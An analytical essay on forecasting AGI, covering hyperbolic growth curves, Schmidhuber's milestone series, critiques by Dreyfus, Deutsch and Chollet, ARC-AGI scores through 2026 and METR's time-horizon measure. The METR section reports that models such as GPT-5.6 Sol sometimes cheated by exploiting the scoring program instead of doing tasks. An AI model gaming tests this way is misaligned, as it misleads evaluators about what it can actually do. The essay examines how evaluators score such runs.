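Population figures provide better evidence of hyperbolic growth, because nobody has to decide which events were important. In a 1960 paper described by Korotayev, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to the world's population between AD 1 and 1958. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. In Korotayev's rounded version, the population in year t is 215,000/(2027 − t) million. This gives about 3.8 billion people in 1970, close to the true figure, but about 31 billion in 2020, when there were actually fewer than 8 billion. Population growth had begun to fall below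 the curve in the early 1970s, about half a century before the date at which the curve becomes infinite.

Korotayev concludes that a date like 2029 marks roughly when an acceleration gives way to a slowdown, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. Modis interprets his own list similarly and places the fastest change around 2000. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, also describes growth as slowing for the past forty years, but its author expects it to speed up again eventually. The post sketches periods of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years that converge around 2043. But the author has "little idea" whether the acceleration will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, so even someone who expects hyperbolic growth may be unable to date its end to within fifty years.

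### Who chooses the events

Schmidhuber raised some of the best objections to his lists himself. He was very interested in seeing the Omega point and, born in 1963, could not expect to live long past 2040. He admits that this may have led him to find patterns that fit his wishes and ignore others.

He also imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on the most important recent events. Printing came to Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. The gaps halve, so the historian would wrongly expect history to converge around 1540. Schmidhuber's computing series has only one more gap than this example. He similarly criticizes Kurzweil for relying on historians who were all contemporary and so presumably shared the same bias towards recent events.

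His last objection could explain the whole pattern. People's memories, and the history books of entire societies, may give equal space to periods that double in length as they get further away. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as the period from two to four lifetimes ago, which is half as long. If a writer takes one event from each period, the gaps between events will roughly halve towards the present regardless of what happened.

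One could test this explanation with old lists of milestones. Lists written in 1800 or 1900 should converge soon after those dates if the pattern comes from memory, but around 2030 or 2040 if history is really heading for a singularity then. Modis and Panov used independent sources, but this can't settle the question because both men were looking back from about the same time.

Schmidhuber's later work shows how much freedom there is in choosing the events for such a list. His talk *When creative machines overtake man* (2012) tells the same history, but each gap between events is a quarter as long as the one before. It leaves out every second entry, including the start of the industrial revolution and the invention of writing, which he had earlier called the most important invention of recorded history. The Omega point stays in 2040, but the next event moves from 2020 to 2030.

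The computing series depends on omissions too. Schmidhuber dismisses the fifty years before the Web as "rather predictable, incremental progress", although engineers invented the transistor and the integrated circuit in that time. Modis counts the transistor as a milestone, at about 1950. Adding it to Schmidhuber's list would leave nine years between Zuse's computer and the transistor, then forty between the transistor and the Web, so the gaps would no longer shrink.

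Modis partly avoids choosing between events by combining them. His milestone for 50 years ago covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. These happened over many years, so anyone who gives them a single date has some choice about which date to use. He also combines the Cambrian explosion, when many major groups of animals appeared, with the first trees, insects and reptiles, and dates them all to 430 million years ago. Panov dates the Cambrian explosion alone to between 590 and 510 million years ago.

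Recent events have the most influence on the end date, but their importance is the hardest to judge. In a commentary printed with Schmidhuber's updated forecast (Schmidhuber 2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello complained that he had "tendentiously picked" advances to suit the kind of AI he worked on. They thought the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium was IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, and had little regard for his neural networks. Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, while Watson now looks like a minor event. Their complaint about selection was still fair, and their own choice of Watson is a good example of the problem.

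### Testing the series on 2015 and 2027

Schmidhuber published the computing series in 2003, so events around 2015 are an out-of-sample test of his forecast. Applying his 10% error to the 25 years between 2015 and 2040 gives a window from mid-2012 to mid-2017.

A defender of the forecast can argue that it came true. During those years, neural networks overtook older methods in image and speech recognition, and a program based on them beat one of the world's best Go players. Many people would call these advances a radical change in computing.

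But Schmidhuber was also confident in *The New AI* that the upheaval of 2015, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and a search through possible programs like that of his Gödel machine. The networks that succeeded instead adjust their connections to fit examples and don't prove that a change to their own code will be useful. He was therefore wrong about the method, although his vaguer prediction of a radical change can count as correct.

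The vague prediction was easy to fulfil. Computing has changed so quickly that most five-year periods since the Second World War include something that could count as a radical change, such as the microprocessor in 1971, the IBM personal computer in 1981 or the iPhone in 2007. A correct forecast is good evidence for a theory only if the forecast would probably have been wrong if the theory were false.

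The next event in the computing series after 2015 falls in mid-2027. With a 10% error, its window runs from spring 2026 to autumn 2028. The lifetimes series adds an event in 2020, and the series from the 2012 talk adds one in 2030. Together, the windows for 2015, 2020, 2027 and 2030 cover about thirteen and a half of the eighteen and a half years from mid-2012 to the end of 2030, so someone who chooses among the three series after an event has happened will probably find a window that contains it.

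A stricter test would also count events that happen at the wrong time. If the gaps are halving, nothing as important as the Web should happen between the events of 2015 and 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, roughly in the middle of that gap. If ChatGPT was a revolution of the same rank, the computing series has already failed. A defender could reply that ChatGPT was only a consequence of the earlier breakthrough in neural networks, just as Schmidhuber treated the transistor as incremental progress. For the test to be fair, the defender would have to state in advance a rule for telling revolutions from incremental progress.

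Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, proposed a clearer test in another commentary on Schmidhuber's 2012 update. He did not discuss the milestones, but he doubted that the contests Schmidhuber's networks had won, such as reading handwriting, had much to do with human or animal intelligence. He would be impressed by a robot that could build a model crane from Meccano parts after seeing a picture of one. This test is clearer because anyone watching could tell whether the robot had built the crane, even if they disagreed about whether the task is a good measure of intelligence.

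One could test Schmidhuber's series of computing milestones by asking historians who have never heard of it to name the five most important events in computing since 1990. The series would fail the test if they disagreed widely, or if most of their dates fell far from 2015, 2027, 2034 and 2037. However, the historians couldn't judge those events with hindsight until the 2040s. By 2039, the series requires revolutions less than a year apart. Their absence would be hard to explain away, but the forecast would be of little use by then.

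## The objection that progress toward general intelligence is flat

Kurzweil and Schmidhuber extend rising curves. Several critics reply that general intelligence has not risen, so forecasters have no trend in it to extend. The most careful versions of this objection come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher François Chollet. Only Chollet also built a test, and claims that used to be matters of opinion can now be checked against seven years of scores on it.

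### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In 2012 Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, revived the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's objection that AI optimists commit a "first step fallacy". Once they had a program that did some small part of what people do, they assumed that more steps of the same kind would lead to the rest. Dreyfus compared them to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. *Mind Over Machine*, which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, makes the same comparison with someone who climbs a tree and hopes to reach the moon.

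The climber can't work out where the hill ends from his altitudes so far, even if he measured them perfectly. If he gains 300 metres an hour, a straight line fits those altitudes well, and extending it gives a date for reaching the sky even though the hill doesn't go that high.

Dreyfus also made a much stronger claim, that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI at all, or that AI was even possible. The hill comparison doesn't support this, because it relies on everyone already knowing that hills stop short of the sky, and nobody knows that computer programs have an equivalent limit. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) had made a similar reply to Dreyfus's early work, arguing that a critic who can't imagine an algorithm for a task hasn't shown that none exists.

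Dreyfus blamed the failure of early AI on its attempt to write intelligence down as features, rules and representations. Today's leading systems learn from examples, so that criticism doesn't apply to them. But the warning against assuming that early successes are first steps toward general intelligence applies to any method.

### Deutsch's "no progress whatever"

Deutsch, who works at Oxford on the quantum theory of computation, has no doubt that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. Yet in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon* he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in its six decades.

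He thinks researchers lack a theory of how minds create new explanations. A program that extracts patterns from past observations can't do this, he argues, because a new explanation isn't contained in the observations it explains. In his view, improving such programs in the hope of getting AGI is like building ever taller skyscrapers and expecting them to fly. He held to this view in a later talk, which Deutsch and Siskin summarise in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* with the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

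If Deutsch is right, every AI test score could rise while progress toward AGI stayed at zero. But that lack of progress wouldn't help predict when AGI will arrive either. Deutsch allowed that researchers might be only one idea away from AGI, although it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. In that case, progress would stay at zero until somebody had the idea and then jump, so sixty years at zero would look the same whether the idea was a year or a century away.

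Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, replied to Deutsch the same year. He attributed the absence of AGI to weak hardware, little funding and the difficulty of integrating the parts. In his view, the components of a human mind work closely together, much as the organs of a body do, so a machine with most of the right components may still do very little. If so, researchers could make progress for years before much of it became visible.

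Since 2012, companies have bought vastly more computing power and spent vastly more on research, and AI systems have become far more capable. This fits the first two of Goertzel's explanations better than the idea that only philosophy was missing. His third explanation fits less well, because much of the improvement came from training large neural networks rather than fitting together specialised parts. It also relies on hidden progress, which anyone can claim, so it is weak unless it comes with a prediction of when that progress should become visible.

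### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, put the objection in a testable form. He separates skill from the efficiency with which a system acquires it. Suppose two people speak Portuguese equally well, one after six months of lessons and the other after thirty years. They would get the same mark on a language exam, but they have shown very different abilities to learn. Chollet thinks AI researchers had been measuring only skill, as the exam does. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task without making it any better at handling new ones.

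He defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights and averages of his full formula, the contribution of one task is roughly

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. A system that needs a million games to learn what another learns in ten has a much larger denominator, so it scores lower even if both eventually play equally well.

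To measure this, Chollet made 1,000 puzzles that he called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle typically shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The rules involve only things that young children grasp, such as objects, small numbers, symmetry and goals. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising the answer to one doesn't solve the next.

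The puzzles only partly control the denominator. They limit what a solver needs to know, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles first. A rising score may therefore reflect better learning or more practice.

### ARC scores up to April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Language models improved enormously at writing, coding and examinations in that time, so these results were the strongest evidence that progress toward general intelligence was flat. But the flat trend applied only to language models. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of a hidden set of tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet later said that about half the tasks could be solved by this kind of brute-force search, so even the 20% score overstated how well a program could learn.

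In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The version released the following April scored only 53% on its medium setting, which was still ten times GPT-4o's score. A change of method had ended the flat trend, after four years in which larger models had barely raised scores.

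ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up around these puzzles, published a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Within weeks, the 2030 forum post listed the run of zeros on it and called the result a flat line. But a new ARC test starts near zero partly because its designers look for puzzles that people can solve and current AI can't. A plot of only the newest version will therefore show hardly any progress. One commenter under the post made this point, and another guessed that models might "grok" such puzzles in a generation or two and jump to very high scores, as they had on many earlier tests.

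### The rise on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The second commenter was right. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 5% in April 2025 to about 16% in July, 54% in December and 85% in February 2026. By July 2026 they had reached 92.5%. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, requires the solver to play a simple turn-based game without instructions, finding out by trial what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", because the solver sees everything at once and gives an answer. ARC-AGI-3's score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a model loses points for solving a game slowly as well as for failing it.

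Scores on this test also began close to zero, and the first new models did no better than their predecessors. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two of them scored below the best result at launch. The table shows their scores beside later ones, all on the semi-private set of games, which ARC Prize withholds from the public.

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-3 score |
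|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | 62.7% |

A critic who looked at the first three rows could have repeated the April 2025 argument word for word, and it would have been just as wrong six months after the launch.

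### Why Astra has two scores

Many news reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of the moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol had to work out the game again on each turn, and in a long game it lost track of what it had already tried.

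OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible, since human testers could remember what they had just been thinking.

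ARC Prize now reports results under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort testers set. With the Provider Adapter harness, it never fell below 96.7% at any setting. Astra could evidently solve nearly all of these games, and much of what the Standard harness tested was how well it could work from its own notes.

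For a trend line, 62.7% is the right figure because the earlier models were tested under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the more popular comparison, 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses, a mistake TNW's own coverage had also made. The 99.9% score still shows that low scores under the Standard harness can come from the test conditions as well as from the model. Test conditions may also explain some of the flat stretch at the start of the table, but nobody can tell how much without retesting the older models.

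### How steady growth can look flat

A test on which every item is too hard produces a floor effect: scores stay near zero even while the ability behind them grows. A standard model from psychological testing shows how. If a model's ability is θ and an item's difficulty is b, the chance of solving the item is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Ability θ and difficulty b are measured in logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, and the chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty. Suppose ability starts six logits below the difficulty of the items and rises by exactly one logit a year. The last column of the table gives the chance of solving none of the items on a test with 120 of them.

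| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Success rate | Chance of a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 74% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 45% |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 11% |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | under 0.1% |

Ability grows at the same speed throughout, but the success rate rises by less than half a percentage point in the first year and by 23 points in the last. Progress would look flat in a plot of the first three years and like a sudden breakthrough in a plot of the last three.

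An ability stuck at −6 also starts flat, and it stays flat. If the growing ability began at −6, a run of zeros would eventually help distinguish the two cases, because the growing ability would score three zeros in a row only about 4% of the time. But a critic who has seen only zeros doesn't know where the ability began. If it started ten logits below the items and rose by one logit a year, it would score zero on all of its first four annual tests about 84% of the time. An ability stuck at ten logits below would do so about 98% of the time, so four years of zeros would hardly favour one explanation over the other.

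The same arithmetic is also a reason for optimists to be cautious, because a score of zero is compatible with hidden growth but isn't evidence of it. If forecasters attribute every flat trend to a floor effect, their forecasts can't be tested.

Separating the two cases requires easier items that test the same ability. In April 2025, ARC-AGI-1 provided such items, in the same format and by the same designer as ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen from 5% to more than 50% just before the models that scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2 came out. This was good evidence that the near-zero scores reflected a floor effect, but not proof. ARC-AGI-2 might have required a further ability that the older puzzles didn't test, as the forum poster could reasonably have suspected.

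Commenters under the post also argued about how to measure growth from such a low starting point. One calculated that a rise from 0.8% to 4% in about a year was roughly two doublings. The author joked that by some accounts a rise from zero is infinite growth. Percentage growth is hard to interpret this close to zero, and logits are a better measure. The rise from 0.8% to 4% is about 1.6 logits. At that pace, scores would have reached 92.5% in autumn 2028. They reached it in July 2026, so even a forecast that took the trend seriously would have been more than two years late.

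The model fits ARC-AGI-3 less neatly because the score measures efficiency as well as success, but it still shows that the early gain was larger than the percentages suggest. The rise from 0.50% to 7.8%, barely visible on an ordinary chart, is about 2.8 logits, while the rise from 30.2% to 62.7% is about 1.4. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra's games suggests one reason the scores rose so abruptly. Its staff had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Instead, they saw something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a system that has understood how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

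### The objections after the rise

The claim that scores on these puzzles were flat, and would remain so for years, is false. This removes one piece of evidence for the 2030 post's forecast but doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. The post gave more than a dozen reasons, including surveys of experts and the lack of visible effects on productivity, and the puzzle scores don't affect most of them.

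Critics answer that ARC was never a test for AGI. The forum post made this point at the time, quoting Chollet's January 2025 remark that passing the first ARC test shows a system has more than zero fluid intelligence but "says rather little" about how close it is to a human being. A commenter accused Chollet of moving the goalposts, since he had written in 2019 that ARC could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence. Chollet's two statements are compatible if ARC tests for something that general intelligence requires, because a system could pass and still lack other things it requires.

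But clearing a low bar is still some evidence of progress. The author had also written that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress toward AGI, and that several years without one would show slow progress or none. By that standard, the July 2026 result was progress, and it came quickly. A critic who treats a score of zero as important evidence can't dismiss 92.5% on the same test as irrelevant.

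It is harder to say how much progress this was. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it isn't claiming the model is AGI. TNW quotes Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a bolder view from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who thought people would look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the moment when AGI was created. The same article describes the Provider Adapter as scaffolding that rival developers can't use, but OpenAI says it consists of settings available to everyone who builds on its models. A better reason to doubt Brockman is that ARC Prize's games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals that the real world often lacks.

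Chollet's version of the objection has changed the most. He asked for efficiency, and ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind, the number of actions needed to finish a level. For a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter and its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Some years earlier, a commenter on a sceptical essay had said that AGI might be closer than he thought if an AI could learn an Atari game in roughly as many tries as a person, which is almost what Astra did.

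The remaining dispute is over which experience to count. A November 2025 forum post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, counts training. Its example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. Even if a human professional needs 23 years, a deliberately exaggerated estimate, AlphaStar needed at least 2,500 times as much experience. Astra's action counts leave out any training before its first move, which Chollet's formula includes in its denominator. The human testers also had decades of experience and brains shaped by evolution, and there is no agreed way to measure these on the same scale as an AI's training. A critic can therefore accept every ARC-AGI-3 score and still hold that AI learns inefficiently.

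The November post also expresses doubt that AI has made much progress in generalisation over ten years. Its evidence is the claim that language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field. That argument is weaker now, because by July 2026 OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

Deutsch could accept such results without changing his mind. ARC Prize found that Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of symbolic rules, wrote them in its own shorthand and used them to plan. This somewhat resembles forming an explanation and testing it. Deutsch could answer that a designer wrote each game from a small stock of ideas, so finding its rules is not the same as creating knowledge that nobody had. The mathematical results are harder for him to dismiss. To keep the claim of "no progress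 whatever" testable, he would need to name an achievement that requires the missing theory and that today's methods will not reach.

The scores don't refute Dreyfus, because he never denied that AI systems were improving. Someone who thinks progress on ARC will stop short of general intelligence will see ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3 as stages of that same limited progress. His point still limits what a forecaster can conclude from a rising curve. But it gives no estimate of where progress will stop, and it would have applied equally well to any technology that eventually succeeded.

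### "Flat so far, so not by 2030"

Predicting that flat progress will continue is a form of trend extrapolation, though critics often present it as an alternative. Going from "AI has made no progress on this" to "AI will not get there by 2030" requires assuming that progress will stay flat, and that assumption needs the same support as any other extrapolation.

*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), the sceptical essay on which the Atari comment appeared, is unusually open about this, calling extrapolation from the current rate of progress the simplest argument against AGI within ten years. Its author expected ground-breaking results to come all the time if AGI were near, but could think of none since the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, more than two years earlier. The essay puts the chance of AGI by late 2028 at no more than 1–2%.

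The essay also gives a reason for extending the line. When people invest heavily in a technology, qualities that vary by degree, such as the top speed of cars, tend to improve smoothly, so a leap from little progress to AGI would be unusual. This argument is sensible for ability but weaker for visible results, because ability that rises smoothly can still produce scores that stay near zero for years and then rise sharply. The essay acknowledges part of this problem. It grants that the lack of breakthroughs would be only weak evidence if impressive results appeared just before AGI, but argues that such a late burst is unlikely.

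The essay's example of a relevant breakthrough was a system that plays many board or video games well after training on only one. Astra's results don't quite meet this description, since its training was far broader than one game, but they are much closer to it than anything that existed in 2018. The essay's ten-year forecast period has two years left, and only AGI itself could show its 1–2% forecast to be wrong. Its assumption about the pace of progress was easier to test, and turned out to be wrong.

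A critic can avoid this problem by explaining why the line is flat instead of extending it. The November 2025 post puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%, based mainly on limits to data, electricity and how well current methods can learn from video. If those limits are real, they would hold back AGI even while puzzle scores rise. But an estimate that low leaves almost no room for a mistake about any of them. The flat line also lasted only a few months after the April 2025 forum post described it.

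## Attempts to measure general capability as one curve

A single test, such as one version of ARC-AGI, can track progress only for a short time, because weak models all score near the minimum and strong models all score near the maximum. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the maximum on leading tests within two years of the tests' release. To plot a trend over many years, a forecaster needs a scale that gives both weak and strong models a meaningful score.

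METR builds a single scale of AI capability from the time people need to complete tasks. Epoch AI combines scores from many overlapping tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues grade models on abilities that psychologists measure in people. Anyone who extends one of these curves should first check its construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures.

### METR's 50% time horizon

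Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* how METR, a non-profit, measures the time horizon. The original collection had 170 tasks, nearly all in software. Sixty-six tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 take a minute to 30 hours, and the other seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each.

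METR first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which leaves out almost half the attempts on the longer tasks.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program decides whether it succeeded. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

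p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, p is the model's chance of success, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For example, if h is one hour and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task.

METR uses the same model from psychological testing that explains the floor effect, except in how it measures difficulty. Psychologists usually estimate an item's difficulty from the number of people who fail it. METR instead uses the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, which lets METR express an AI system's ability in minutes or hours.

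METR publishes its current values on a regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The table takes the GPT-2 value from Kwa and colleagues and most of the later values from the rounded figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
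| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is secondhand and comes from a changed set of tasks, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add it to the table as the next point.

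*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon isn't the time an agent can work unattended. It also isn't the time the model takes to do a task. Given a task that takes a person 12 hours, a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish in 20 minutes or fail after two minutes.

### What 50% success means

Most jobs require a success rate well above 50%, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours and 24 minutes. The same curve implies 95% success on tasks of about 24 minutes and 99% on tasks of three and a half minutes. These last two figures are only illustrative, because METR has too little data to measure success rates that high.

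Requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers the whole curve but hardly changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The level still matters for judging what a model can do today. A 50% success rate may be good enough when a person can check the result quickly, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, but not when a mistake could go unnoticed.

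The phrase "half the time" is also a little misleading. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on its newer collection of 228 tasks. If repeated runs on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So at its 50% horizon, a model is likely to succeed nearly every time on some tasks and fail nearly every time on others. Running it again helps less than it would if every run had a 50% chance of success.

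### Too few very long tasks

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. In 2026, METR began to run out of tasks that were hard enough for the best models. According to Lee, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower bound is less than twice GPT-5's horizon, and the upper bound is more than 20 times GPT-5's horizon. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

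METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks and excludes models above that limit when fitting the trend. This is a ceiling effect, in which models can keep improving after the test stops measuring the improvement.

METR also has few long tasks, and if those it chose happen to be unusually easy for AI, its horizon estimates will be too high for every strong model. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model.

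*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, makes the stronger claim that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves even one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the straight line on the chart. A few extra successes near the top can indeed move a horizon a long way. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons. The exponential growth is therefore a finding rather than an assumption, because the formula can't make developers release better models at a regular pace.

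Cheating adds to the uncertainty because a model may pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. In June 2026, METR published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider them robust.

A made-up example shows how much the scoring matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of 16 hours each. It solves four honestly, fails four and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 60% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the tester excludes those runs. With β at 0.86, these tasks alone would give horizons of 10, 26 and 16 hours. None of the three choices is obviously right, because the model might have solved the two tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible, but its runs don't show whether it could have.

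### Whether human time measures difficulty

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised METR's chart, arguing that the time a person needs for a task is not a sensible measure of how hard it is for a machine. Many examples support their objection. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that simple spatial reasoning is quick for people but hard for AI, and that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

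On METR's own tasks, though, Kwa and colleagues found that human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Tasks of the same length still varied widely in difficulty. Because the tasks were mostly software tasks, researchers have to check that the relationship holds before using human time for other kinds of work.

Researchers have found a much weaker relationship between human completion time and AI success in other areas. Nguyen and Fithian describe a METR study of video understanding in which the two had little correlation. They also cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines AGI by economic work. If task length doesn't predict success in most jobs, a statement such as "AI can now do eight-hour tasks"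 has no clear meaning for those jobs.

Even in software, equal distances on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

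Their version was better than METR's at predicting the results of tasks it hadn't been fitted to, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models from the GPT-4 era with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the study changes the early part of the chart more than the recent part. It also means that nobody can assume difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks that take weeks or months.

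Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's curve may therefore be a good measure of software ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

### Whose time counts

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to do some of METR's own programming work as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two hours and 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues used only a small set of problems for this comparison, but it suggests that a long horizon partly reflects the time people need to learn unfamiliar code.

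Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. A bias that makes every task look twice as long would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. A bias that grows with task length would also change the doubling time, and METR's task lengths could have this kind of bias. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. People probably fail long tasks more often than short ones, so these estimates may matter most for the newest models.

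### Work without an automatic score

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer. Witkin points out that they also involve no other agents, and that few involve limited resources or penalties for mistakes. In many jobs, an employee has to work out what the problem is, negotiate with colleagues and live with the consequences of a bad decision.

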